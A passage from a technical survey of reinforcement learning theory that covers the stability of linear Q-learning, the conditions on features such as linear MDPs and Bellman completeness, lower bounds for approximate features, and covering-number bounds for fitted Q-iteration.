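Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, show what can happen without such a condition. In their simplest example, a cost-minimizing agent has two actions and one nonnegative feature, so the greedy policy depends only on the sign of the weight. Plotted against the weight, the average update consists of two straight lines, one for each greedy policy, that meet where the weight is zero. Under some fixed behaviour policies, the update is largest at that point and decreases on both sides. If its largest value is negative, the update never vanishes and the algorithm has no solution. If its largest value is positive, there are two solutions, and the average update pushes any weight below the lower one towards minus infinity.

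A behaviour policy that follows the current estimate avoids this runaway growth. Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights of linear Q-learning then stay bounded, and Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$*, gave the first rate. Their algorithm has no target network, stored data, projection or regularization. The behaviour policy is an $\varepsilon$-softmax policy,

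$$\mu_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal A|}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\exp\big(\kappa_\theta\,\phi(s,a)^\top\theta\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\kappa_\theta\,\phi(s,a')^\top\theta\big)},\qquad \kappa_\theta=\frac{\kappa_0}{\max(1,\|\theta\|)}.$$

Larger values of $\kappa_0$ make the policy greedier. Dividing by $\|\theta\|$ keeps the policy from changing abruptly when the weights are large. The theorem has these conditions:

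- The state and action spaces are finite, and the Markov chain under uniformly random actions is irreducible and aperiodic.
- The step size is $\alpha/(t+t_0)^{\xi}$ with $\xi$ above 0.5 and at most 1, and $t_0$ is large enough.
- $\kappa_0$ is large enough, and $\varepsilon<(1-\gamma)^2/\big[(1-\gamma)^2+\gamma^2\big]$.

Under these conditions, the expected squared length of the weights is at most a term that decays to zero plus a constant. The proof also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix to be positive, which is equivalent to the features being linearly independent, but the theorem does not list this as an assumption.

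The limit on $\varepsilon$ comes from the on-policy argument. If the behaviour policy were exactly greedy, Q-learning would be on-policy and the average update would pull large weights inward with strength proportional to $1-\gamma$. Uniform exploration reduces this strength to

$$(1-\gamma)-\gamma\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is positive exactly when $\varepsilon$ is below the limit. The limit is about 0.0028 at $\gamma=0.95$ and 0.0001 at $\gamma=0.99$, or one uniformly random action in 10,000. $\kappa_0$ must be large as well. With two actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and covariance eigenvalues between 0.1 and 0.5, the formula of Liu and colleagues requires a $\kappa_0$ above about 230, which is close to greedy wherever the estimated values differ noticeably.

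Liu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem on which Q-learning is known to be unstable. The weights stayed bounded in all ten runs of 1,500 steps. The runs used a constant step size and $\gamma=0.99$, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, about a thousand times the theorem's limit. They therefore suggest that the algorithm is stable well beyond the proven conditions, but they do not test the theorem. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conjectures that other smooth approximations of the greedy policy would also work, provided they keep the uniform exploration and the scaling by $\|\theta\|$.

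Weights that stay bounded may still be inaccurate, and they may not converge. The constant in the bound does not shrink with more data, and the theorem does not limit how much value the resulting policy loses. Mehta and Meyn note that, under similar conditions, the equation Q-learning is meant to solve has at least one solution. They construct a problem with two features in which $Q^*$ is in the linear class and the equation still has two solutions. In ten runs from the same starting weights, nine converged to one solution and one approached the other. Switching to residual minimization does not help, because the squared Bellman error also has two local minima in one of their examples.

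SARSA is an on-policy control method that computes its label from the action the agent actually takes next. Melo and colleagues prove that it converges with probability 1 in finite state spaces if the policy always keeps some exploration and changes slowly enough with the weights. The proof no longer applies as exploration goes to zero, because the policy approaches the greedy one, which changes abruptly when the top two actions swap rank. For features that sort states into bins, Mehta and Meyn cite results that prove Q-learning converges and give explicit bounds on the performance of the learned policy.

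## Choosing features: the conditions that theory requires

The estimators in the previous section recover a good value function only if the features suit the environment. Theorists use four main conditions for this, which differ in what must be linear in the features. The strongest requires the transition probabilities to be linear, and the weakest requires this only of a single function, $Q^*$.

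### Linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, the rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in the known features:

$$R(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_R,\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s').$$

The function $\psi$ assigns $d$ numbers to each next state. The learner knows $\phi$ but neither $\theta_R$ nor $\psi$.

Any tabular MDP is a linear MDP with one-hot features, because $\psi(s')$ can list the probability of reaching $s'$ from each state-action pair. For an example with fewer features, suppose a hospital sends each patient to one of three wards, and the ward alone determines the expected reward and how the patient's condition changes. The three features are the probabilities of being sent to each ward, given the patient's condition and the treatment. Three weights are then enough, however many conditions a patient can have.

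In a linear MDP, every Bellman backup is linear. Let $f$ be any function of state and action, linear or not. Its backup is

$$(\mathcal T f)(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_R+\gamma\sum_{s'}\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')\max_{a'}f(s',a')=\phi(s,a)^\top\Big(\theta_R+\gamma\sum_{s'}\psi(s')\max_{a'}f(s',a')\Big).$$

The term in brackets does not depend on $s$ or $a$, so it is a weight vector. The same steps work for a fixed policy, with $f(s',\pi)$ in place of the maximum. $Q^*$ and every $Q^\pi$ equal their own Bellman backups, so they are linear too.

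The linear MDP condition is demanding because it limits the rank of the transition matrix, which has a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state. Under this condition, the matrix is a product of two matrices with inner dimension $d$, the number of features, so its rank is at most $d$. If deterministic actions can lead to 10,000 different states, a linear MDP needs at least 10,000 features.

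### Linear Bellman completeness

Fitted Q-iteration with linear features never needs the backup of an arbitrary function, only those of functions in its own class. Linear Bellman completeness therefore requires that for every weight vector $\theta$ there is a $\theta'$ with

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\theta'=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}\phi(s',a')^\top\theta\Big]\qquad\text{for all }(s,a).$$

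Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) split this condition into two requirements in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*. Setting $\theta=0$ shows that the rewards must be linear in the features, and subtracting the rewards shows that the expected next value must be linear too. For episodes of fixed length, most papers use separate features and weights at each step, so $\theta$ belongs to step $h+1$ and $\theta'$ to step $h$.

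Every linear MDP is complete, but not every complete problem is a linear MDP. For example, if an environment has no rewards and the only feature equals 1 everywhere, the class contains only constant functions. The backup of a constant $c$ is $\gamma c$, so the class is complete whatever the transitions are. A linear MDP with this feature would need $P(s'\mid s,a)=\psi(s')$, which means the next state could not depend on the current state or action.

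This example is an extreme case of state aggregation, with all states in one group. Jiang and Xie note that aggregation is complete when the grouping is a bisimulation, meaning that for each action, states in the same group have the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group. They may still differ in which state they reach within a group, which a linear MDP with the group features would not allow.

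The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a more practical example. In this standard problem of control theory, the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. Wu, Sekhari and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics*, note that it is complete for a convex subset of the linear functions. In one dimension, let the state be $x$, the action $u$, the reward $-(x^2+u^2)$ and the next state $x+u+w$, where the noise $w$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The features are $x^2$, $xu$, $u^2$ and 1. Take a function in the class,

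$$f(x,u)=c-(px^2+2qxu+ru^2),\qquad r>0.$$

The best action in state $x$ is $-(q/r)x$, and it has value $c-kx^2$ with $k=p-q^2/r$. The backup of $f$ is therefore

$$-(x^2+u^2)+\gamma\big(c-k\sigma^2-k(x+u)^2\big),$$

which is again a combination of the four features. The restriction to a subset is necessary because the maximum over actions is infinite when $r$ is negative. If $f$ is concave, $k$ is not negative, so the backup is concave too and stays in the subset.

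The LQR is not a linear MDP with these features. If it were, the probability of landing in any interval would be a quadratic function of $x$ and $u$. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and a quadratic function that is bounded for all real $x$ and $u$ must be constant. The next state would then not depend on the current state or action.

When backups leave the class only slightly, the inherent Bellman error measures by how much. With $f_\theta(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, it is

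$$\mathcal I=\sup_{\theta\in\mathcal B}\ \inf_{\theta'\in\mathcal B}\ \sup_{s,a}\big|\phi(s,a)^\top\theta'-(\mathcal T f_\theta)(s,a)\big|,\qquad \mathcal B=\{\theta:\ |\phi(s,a)^\top\theta|\le D\text{ for all }(s,a)\}.$$

The bound $D$ on the values is essential because multiplying $\theta$ by 10 also multiplies the expected next value and its distance from the class by 10. The 2024 preprint of the paper by Wu, Sekhari and colleagues defines the error over all weight vectors, without such a bound. The error is then either zero or infinite, so this definition cannot describe a class that is only nearly complete.

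### Linear value functions

The third condition applies only to true value functions. For every policy $\pi$, there must be a $\theta^\pi$ with

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^\pi\qquad\text{for all }(s,a).$$

This condition suits least-squares policy iteration, which estimates the value of one policy after another. Linear MDPs satisfy it. Zanette and colleagues prove that the condition neither implies completeness nor follows from it.

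A chain with one state per step, no rewards, and two actions with features $+1$ and $-1$ satisfies this condition but is not complete. Every policy has value zero, so $\theta^\pi=0$ works for all of them. But with $\theta=1$, the best next value is 1 whichever action the agent takes now, so the backup is $\gamma$ for both actions. No function in the class equals this backup, because each one assigns the two actions opposite values.

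Conversely, a linear class can be complete without representing the value function of every policy. Suppose an undiscounted two-step episode starts in state A or state B. Each has one action, with feature 1, and leads to its own final state. Each final state has two actions, one with feature 0 and reward 0 and one with feature 1 and reward 1. With weight $\theta$ on the final step, both final states have value $\max(0,\theta)$, so the backup is the same at A and B, and the class is complete. But a policy that takes the rewarded action after A and the other action after B has value 1 from A and 0 from B, while the single first-step feature can only assign A and B the same value.

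Some theorems assume completeness under $\mathcal T^\pi$ for every candidate policy $\pi$ instead. If the candidates include all policies, this comes close to requiring a linear MDP. To see why, take two policies that differ only in state $s'$, where one takes $a_1$ and the other $a_2$. The difference between their backups of $f$ is

$$\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(f(s',a_1)-f(s',a_2)\big).$$

Both backups are linear in the features, so $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is also linear in them, provided some function in the class has different values for the two actions. The argument fails only at states where all actions have the same features.

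The weakest condition is that $Q^*(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^*$ for some $\theta^*$. It follows from linearity for every policy, because $Q^*$ is the value of an optimal policy. It also follows from completeness, because value iteration that starts in a complete class stays there and converges to $Q^*$. It is weaker than both, as the example with A and B shows if the final-step feature is replaced with a separate indicator for each of the four final pairs. $Q^*$ is still 1 at both A and B, so it is linear. The class is no longer complete, because the weights can now give the two final states different values. The policy that acts differently after A and B still has a nonlinear value.

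| Condition | What must be linear in the features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | Rewards and all transition probabilities | One-hot features; the three wards |
| Bellman completeness | The backup of every linear function | One constant feature and no rewards; the LQR |
| Linear $Q^\pi$ for every policy | The true value of every policy | No rewards, with features $+1$ and $-1$ |
| Linear $Q^*$ | The optimal value function | A and B with four final-step indicators |

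The examples in the last three rows do not satisfy the linear MDP condition, and the example in the last row satisfies none of the other three conditions. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, cite results showing that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn under the assumption of a linear $Q^*$ alone unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt.

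### How an extra feature can break completeness

In ordinary regression, adding a feature never increases the approximation error, so a user whose model underfits can add features until it fits, though this requires more data. Adding a feature can break Bellman completeness, however, because the larger class also contains more functions whose backups it must represent.

Consider a chain of three states with one action and no rewards, in which state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to itself. The constant feature alone is complete, as before. Now add an indicator of state 3. Every function in the class has the same value at states 1 and 2. The table shows the backup of the new feature:

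| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator of state 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Its backup | 0 | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |

The backup gives states 1 and 2 different values, so it lies outside the class. Among functions with values between $-1$ and 1, the error is largest for the one with values $-1$, $-1$ and 1. Its backup is $-\gamma$, $\gamma$ and $\gamma$, which the nearest function in the class approximates with a maximum error of $\gamma$. The inherent Bellman error therefore rises from 0 to $\gamma$, although $Q^*$ is zero and both classes contain it. Also adding an indicator of state 2 would restore completeness, since the features would then be equivalent to a table.

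The other three conditions still hold when features are added, because the new weights can be zero. A user with good reason to believe that the problem is a linear MDP can therefore add features, and the only drawback is needing more data. If completeness comes from a special structure, as with bisimulation or the LQR, any additional feature has to preserve that structure.

Fitted Q-iteration can converge without completeness. The two features in the chain sort the states into the groups {1, 2} and {3}, and the method converges for aggregated states. Golowich and Moitra call completeness necessary for least-squares value iteration, the finite-horizon form of fitted Q-iteration, but only in the sense that the method fails for some incomplete classes.

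### Side conditions on the weights

Finite-sample theorems usually also bound the length of the feature and weight vectors. Zanette and colleagues assume that features have length at most 1, and that any weight vector whose values stay bounded by 1 has length at most $\sqrt d$. Their confidence bounds contain the maximum weight length inside a logarithm, where it has little effect unless the weights grow exponentially with the horizon. It is also a direct factor in the error due to regularization, which shrinks the weights towards zero.

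Wu, Sekhari and colleagues argue that such conditions exclude problems the theory should cover. One of their examples is a linear MDP with three states and one action. With probability $p$, the first state leads to a state with almost no reward, and otherwise to a state with reward 1. The first state's feature vector has length $\sqrt p$. When $p$ is small, the value of the first state is close to 1, so the weights must have length at least about $1/\sqrt p$. At $p=0.0001$ that is 100, while $\sqrt d$ is about 1.4.

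Other work assumes that a backup never increases the length of the weight vector, but this can fail even for tables. In the second example of Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, $S$ first-step states all lead to one state with reward 1. With one-hot features, the final-step weight vector has length 1. Its backup has a weight of 1 for each first-step state, so its length is $\sqrt S$, or 100 for 10,000 states. Zanette and colleagues' condition still holds here, because a table has $d\ge S$ features.

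How restrictive the $\sqrt d$ condition is depends on what the learner knows in advance. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem of 1960 implies that any bounded and closed set of feature vectors spanning $\mathbb R^d$ has an optimal design. This is a probability distribution $\rho$ over the vectors such that

$$G=\sum_z\rho(z)\,zz^\top\qquad\text{satisfies}\qquad v^\top G^{-1}v\le d\quad\text{for every feature vector }v.$$

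Replacing each feature vector $v$ with $G^{-1/2}v/\sqrt d$ and the weights $\theta$ with $\sqrt d\,G^{1/2}\theta$ keeps all the values the same and gives features of length at most 1. The squared length of the new weights is $d\sum_z\rho(z)(z^\top\theta)^2$, which is at most $d$ if the values are at most 1. So a linear change of features always achieves the $\sqrt d$ bound. In the three-state example, dividing the first state's feature vector by $\sqrt p$ is enough.

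Wu, Sekhari and colleagues are doubtful about normalizing the features. The main obstacle is that computing the optimal design needed for this requires every feature vector in advance, while an online learner sees only those of the states it visits. However, their algorithm takes an optimal design as an input, so anyone able to run it could also rescale the features. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, limit only the weights of the immediate rewards to length $\sqrt d$ and let the Q-function weights grow. Their result covers only deterministic transitions.

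### Features that are only approximately right

Features used in practice satisfy these conditions at best approximately. In supervised learning, if a linear function comes within $\zeta$ of the target at every point, the approximation error adds only a term of order $\zeta^2$ to the average squared error of least squares. In reinforcement learning, however, a policy may visit exactly the state-action pairs where the fit is worst.

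Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed how much harm this can do. Their environment is a binary tree with $H$ levels, in which the agent goes left or right at each step and only one leaf has a reward. For any policy, at most one state-action pair per level has a nonzero value, the one on the path to that leaf. The features are nearly orthogonal unit vectors, so the weights at each level can approximate the Q-function by being a multiple of that pair's feature vector. This gives the right value at that pair and nearly zero at every other pair in the level.

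These features approximate $Q^\pi$ for every policy, but they say almost nothing about where the reward is. Du and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs a number of trajectories of order at least

$$\min\{|\mathcal S|,\ 2^H,\ e^{d\zeta^2/16}\}$$

to find a policy within $1/2$ of optimal with probability 0.9. This is true even if the learner knows all the transitions. With $H=50$ and $\zeta=0.1$, the exponential term reaches $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$, at around 55,000 features. Randomly chosen unit vectors work in the construction, so in this environment almost every choice of features is hard. But the bound has no force when $\zeta$ is below about $1/\sqrt d$, and it applies to the worst case, where nothing else is known about the rewards.

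Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, replied that the features are still useful if the learner accepts an error larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$. They start with a single decision without noise, in which the learner queries the rewards of chosen actions and then picks one. The learner queries the actions in an optimal design and fits the weights by least squares, weighted by $\rho$. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the good linear approximation, and let $\Delta_z$ be its error at $z$, which is at most $\zeta$ in size. At any feature vector $v$, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ then satisfy

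$$|v^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)|=\Big|\sum_z\rho(z)\Delta_z\,v^\top G^{-1}z\Big|\le\zeta\sqrt{\sum_z\rho(z)(v^\top G^{-1}z)^2}=\zeta\sqrt{v^\top G^{-1}v}\le\zeta\sqrt d.$$

The estimated reward of every action is therefore within $\zeta(1+\sqrt d)$ of its true value. An exact optimal design can need about $d^2/2$ queries. Lattimore and colleagues use a near-optimal design with at most $4d\log\log d+16$ queries, which raises the error bound to $\zeta(1+\sqrt{2d})$.

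They also prove that the amplification is unavoidable for some features. With suitable features and enough actions, finding an action within $\delta$ of the best takes at least

$$\tfrac12\exp\Big(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\zeta}{\delta}\Big)^2\Big)$$

queries. For 1,000 features, a target of $\delta=2\zeta$ can take 18 trillion queries, while fewer than 8,000 are always enough for $\delta=92\zeta$.

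The same idea extends to reinforcement learning with a simulator when every $Q^\pi$ is linear to within $\zeta$. The learner runs the current policy from the state-action pairs in the design, averages the returns and extends them to all other pairs by least squares. It then switches to the greedy policy and repeats. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the final policy loses at most a constant times

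$$\frac{\zeta\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

using about $d/(\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. With $d=100$, $\gamma=0.95$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is 4,000 times $\zeta$ even before the constant. Values cannot exceed 20 here, so the guarantee is empty unless $\zeta$ is below 0.005, or 0.025% of the range.

Zanette and colleagues find the same $\sqrt d$ factor for online learning, with the inherent Bellman error $\mathcal I$ in place of $\zeta$. When values are at most 1 and every step has $d$ features, their bound on the average loss per episode falls to about $H\sqrt d\,\mathcal I$ as the number of episodes grows. With $H=10$, $d=100$ and $\mathcal I=0.001$, that is 0.1. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, so a tighter analysis could not remove the $\sqrt d$.

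Polynomial guarantees exist for an approximate linear MDP when the total error over all next states is small. A small error in each individual transition probability is not enough, because errors of 0.0001 across a million next states can add up to 100. Du and colleagues show that the exponential lower bound can still hold under this weaker condition.

The $\sqrt d$ factor is a worst case over features, and a user can compute the corresponding factor for a particular set. Lattimore and colleagues define $\lambda_q$ as the largest possible ratio of a linear function's maximum over all actions to its maximum over $q$ queried actions, with those actions chosen to minimize this ratio. With $q$ queries, the learner can estimate all rewards to within any error above $\zeta(1+2\lambda_q)$. If the features sort actions into groups, one query per group gives $\lambda_q=1$, because a linear function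 is constant within each group. The error is then about $3\zeta$, however many groups there are.

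## Measuring the capacity of the function class

Even with exact features, a learner that fits weights to a finite dataset gets the weights slightly wrong. This estimation error depends on the number of samples and on the capacity of the function class, which is how well its functions can fit arbitrary data. Reinforcement learning complicates this because the learner computes its own labels from the same data.

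If a function is chosen before the data arrive and its loss lies between 0 and $B$, then by Hoeffding's inequality its average loss on $n$ independent samples is within $B\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of its expected loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A learner, however, picks its function after seeing the data, and tends to pick one whose average loss happens to be too low. The bound therefore has to hold for every function in the class at once. With $N$ functions, the simplest way to ensure this is to allow each one a failure probability of $\delta/N$, which changes $\ln(2/\delta)$ to $\ln(2N/\delta)$. By the union bound, the chance that any of the $N$ bounds fails is then at most $\delta$. At $\delta=0.05$, a class of a million functions raises the logarithm from 3.7 to 17.5, so the learner needs about five times as much data for the same error bound.

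A linear class contains infinitely many functions even with one weight, so $\ln N$ is infinite. But many of them are nearly identical on any given dataset, and the two measures below ignore negligible differences between functions.

### VC dimension and pseudo-dimension

A class of yes-or-no functions shatters a set of $m$ points if it can produce all $2^m$ labellings of them. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The rules "yes if $x>c$" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule outputs yes at a smaller $x$ and no at a larger one. Rules that output yes exactly on an interval have VC dimension 2.

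A real-valued function can be turned into binary labels by comparing its value at each point with a threshold. A class pseudo-shatters the points $z_1,\dots,z_m$ if there are thresholds $t_1,\dots,t_m$ such that, for every subset of the points, some function in the class exceeds the threshold at exactly the points in that subset. The pseudo-dimension $V$ is the size of the largest set that the class pseudo-shatters.

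Take the two features $1$ and $x$, so that the class consists of all straight lines, and the two points $x=0$ and $x=1$, both with threshold 0. Four choices of weights produce all four patterns:

| Weights | Value at $x=0$ | Value at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,-2)$ | 1 | $-1$ |
| $(-1,2)$ | $-1$ | 1 |
| $(-1,0)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |

Adding a third point at $x=2$ makes this impossible for any thresholds $t_0,t_1,t_2$, because a line's value at 1 is the average of its values at 0 and 2. If $t_1$ is at most the average of $t_0$ and $t_2$, every line above the outer two thresholds is also above the middle one. If $t_1$ is larger than that average, no line is above the middle threshold alone. So the pseudo-dimension is 2.

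The same reasoning works for $d$ features. At $d$ points with linearly independent feature vectors, the weights can produce any $d$ values, and therefore every pattern. Any $d+1$ feature vectors are linearly dependent, so the values at those points satisfy a linear equation that rules out at least one pattern. A linear class with $d$ linearly independent features therefore has pseudo-dimension $d$. Duplicating a feature adds a weight but leaves the pseudo-dimension unchanged. For nonlinear classes, the number of parameters can be a very poor measure of capacity. For example, the functions $\sin(\theta x)$ have one parameter and infinite pseudo-dimension.

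### Covering numbers

An $\varepsilon$-cover of a function class is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of one on the list. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list. Most commonly, two functions are within $\varepsilon$ if they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the data points. We can then apply a union bound to the list, and extending the result to the rest of the class adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon$.

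Haussler proved in 1995 that a class with values between 0 and $M$ and pseudo-dimension $V$ has a covering number of at most

$$e(V+1)\Big(\frac{2eM}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{V}$$

on any set of points, however many there are. With $V=20$, $M=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the fraction is about 544, and the natural logarithm of the bound is

$$1+\ln 21+20\ln 544\approx 4+126=130.$$

The cover may contain $3\times10^{56}$ functions, but the union bound depends only on the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 130. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller adds 46 to the logarithm, while doubling the dimension $V$ nearly doubles it to 257. Sample complexities therefore grow linearly with the dimension and only logarithmically with the accuracy of the cover.

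Linear classes also have small covers in the maximum norm, where two functions must be within $\varepsilon$ at every state and action. Keep adding functions from the class to a list as long as each new one differs from all the others by more than $\varepsilon$ somewhere. Balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around the listed functions do not overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius $M+\varepsilon/2$ in a $d$-dimensional space. Comparing volumes shows that the list has at most

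$$\Big(1+\frac{2M}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{d}$$

functions, and when it can grow no further it is a cover. In the example the logarithm is $20\ln 201\approx106$. The argument needs a bound on the values but none on the length of the weights.

### From a cover to a regression error

Suppose the labels $y$ and all functions in the class $\mathcal F$ take values between 0 and $M$, and the class contains the true regression function $f^*$. For any $f$, let

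$$X_f=(f(z)-y)^2-(f^*(z)-y)^2=(f(z)-f^*(z))\,(f(z)+f^*(z)-2y).$$

The mean of $X_f$ is $\mathbb E[(f-f^*)^2]$, which is the error to bound. Since the second factor is at most $2M$ in size, the variance of $X_f$ is at most $4M^2$ times that same mean. A function close to $f^*$ therefore has a small variance as well as a small error, and Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of the variance, gives a much better bound than Hoeffding's. The least-squares fit $\hat f$ has an average $X_f$ of at most zero on the data, since its squared error is no larger than that of $f^*$. Combining these facts with a union bound over a maximum-norm cover of size $N$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

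$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]\le\frac{10M^2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}+6M\varepsilon.$$

With 20 features, values up to 10 and $\delta=0.05$, a cover at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is too coarse, because the last term of the bound alone is 6. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ the last term is 0.06 and $\ln N$ is 198. With 100,000 samples the bound is then about 2.1, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.4. The ordinary least squares rate $\sigma^2d/n$ would be at most 0.005, since labels between 0 and 10 have a variance of at most 25. The capacity bound has the right dependence on $d$ and $n$, but it is some 400 times larger than the least squares rate, which is too large for planning a study.

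When the class does not contain $f^*$, the variance argument leaves a term proportional to the approximation error times $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$. One can absorb this term by multiplying the approximation error by a constant above 1, which keeps the fast $1/n$ rate for the squared error. Keeping the constant at 1 gives a rate of only $1/\sqrt n$. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, took the slower rate. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* gets the faster rate with a factor of 2 in front of the inherent Bellman error. The faster rate reduces the required sample size from order $1/\epsilon^4$ to order $1/\epsilon^2$. In ordinary regression, convex classes, which include linear classes with bounded values, avoid this trade-off because one can replace $f^*$ in the argument with the best function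 in the class and get the fast rate with a constant of 1.

### Labels that come from the last estimate

The regression bound assumes that the label function is fixed before the data are collected. In round $k$ of fitted Q-iteration, however, the labels contain the maximum of $f_{k-1}$ over the next actions, and the learner fitted $f_{k-1}$ to the same transitions. If $f_{k-1}$ overfits some of them, the errors in the labels in round $k$ can be correlated with the noise in those samples.

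Splitting the data into one batch per round removes the problem, since each batch is independent of the earlier fits, but the 459 rounds needed at $\gamma=0.99$ would leave only 218 of the 100,000 samples for each regression. It is better to make the bound hold for all possible labels at once. The union bound then runs over pairs, with one function for the fit and one for the labels. A maximum-norm cover of the function class also covers the labels, because if $f$ and $f'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, then so do $\max_{a}f(s',a)$ and $\max_{a}f'(s',a)$, however many actions there are. The cover of pairs has $N^2$ elements, and a further factor $K$ accounts for the rounds. In the running example, $\ln(N/\delta)=201$ becomes $\ln(KN^2/\delta)\approx405$. Reusing the data therefore multiplies the required sample size by about 2, whereas splitting multiplies it by 459. For a finite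 class, doubling the logarithm changes only the constant, and Jiang and Xie give a bound of order $V_{\max}^2\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n$ on the squared Bellman error.

Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, use this product of two covering numbers in a setting without discounting, where the goal is the highest long-run reward per step. They assume that the optimal average reward is the same from every starting state. Without a discount factor, repeated backups no longer contract, and the values can grow by the maximum reward $R$ in every round. Their algorithm multiplies the fitted function by $k/(k+2)$ after round $k$, which pulls it back towards zero like weight decay in a neural network. They let the range of the class grow to $kR$ and prove that

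$$\|\mathcal Tf_k-\hat{\mathcal T}f_k\|_\mu^2\le\frac{60(k+2)^2R^2\ln(2KN_kN_{k+1}/\delta)}{n}+3\varepsilon+13\,\varepsilon_B,$$

where $\hat{\mathcal T}f_k$ is the fitted function, $N_k$ is a maximum-norm covering number for round $k$, and $\varepsilon_B$ is the inherent Bellman error.

The growing range increases the sample size needed in this setting. The final loss of average reward is of order $1/K$ plus $K$ times the largest regression error, so reducing it to $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon$ rounds with a regression error of about $\epsilon^2$ each. The bound on the squared error scales as $K^2/n$, so bringing it down to $\epsilon^4$ requires a sample size of order $1/\epsilon^6$. A variant that subtracts a reference value in each round, as classical relative value iteration does, needs only order $1/\epsilon^4$ samples, the rate the same calculation gives when the range stays bounded.

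### The maximum over actions

The maximum over actions needs more care when covers measure average distance on the data, because two functions can be close on the logged pairs $(s,a)$ and far apart at the next states, where they are evaluated to compute the labels. When there are few actions, the learner can add the next states to the set of points, each paired with every action. If two functions differ by at most $\varepsilon/|\mathcal A|$ on average over these points, their maxima differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, because the difference between two maxima is at most the sum of the differences over the actions. Haussler's bound then contains $\varepsilon/|\mathcal A|$ instead of $\varepsilon$, which adds $V\ln|\mathcal A|$ to the logarithm. For the class with $V=20$, having ten actions raises the logarithm from 130 to 176.

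This extra term reflects a real increase in capacity that can occur when we take the maximum over actions. Suppose there are $m$ states and one action for each subset of them, so $2^m$ actions in all. For each subset $B$, let $f_B(s,a)$ be 1 if $a$ is the action for $B$ and $s$ lies in $B$, and 0 otherwise. The class cannot produce all four patterns of 0s and 1s on any two state-action pairs. If some function is 1 at both pairs, they share an action, and since only one function is nonzero for that action, no function is 1 at exactly one of them. The class therefore has pseudo-dimension 1. But $\max_a f_B(s,a)$ is 1 exactly when $s$ lies in $B$, so the class of maxima can produce every pattern on the $m$ states and has pseudo-dimension $m$. With 20 states and about a million actions, taking the maximum raises the pseudo-dimension from 1 to 20.

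With continuous actions, the term $V\ln|\mathcal A|$ is infinite, so the bound is vacuous. *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* therefore replaces the maximum over actions with a search over a restricted set of policies, choosing the one with the highest average estimated value. The bound then depends on the capacity of both the policy set and the value function class.

*Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* extends this idea to actions that are whole curves, such as a robot's movement or the intensity map of a radiation beam. The policy search subtracts a penalty $\lambda\|\pi\|^2$, where the norm is large for policies that choose rough curves. If the policy that always chooses the zero curve is allowed, the penalty keeps $\|\hat\pi\|^2$ below $V_{\max}/\lambda$ plus a term for inexact optimization, which limits the set of policies the bound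 has to cover. In an example with two states, the loss relative to the best policy in a fixed class of smooth policies falls as $n^{-2/9}$ for $n$ logged transitions, up to logarithms, so halving it takes about 23 times as much data.

### Greedy policies and the VC-crossing dimension

The same problem is harder in policy iteration. To evaluate the greedy policy $\pi$ of an earlier estimate $Q'$, the learner uses the labels $r+\gamma f(s',\pi(s'))$. These depend on both $f$ and $Q'$, because $Q'$ determines the action $\pi(s')$. A tiny change in $Q'$ can switch the greedy action at many states and change the labels a lot, so even a maximum-norm cover for $Q'$ does not bound the change in the labels.

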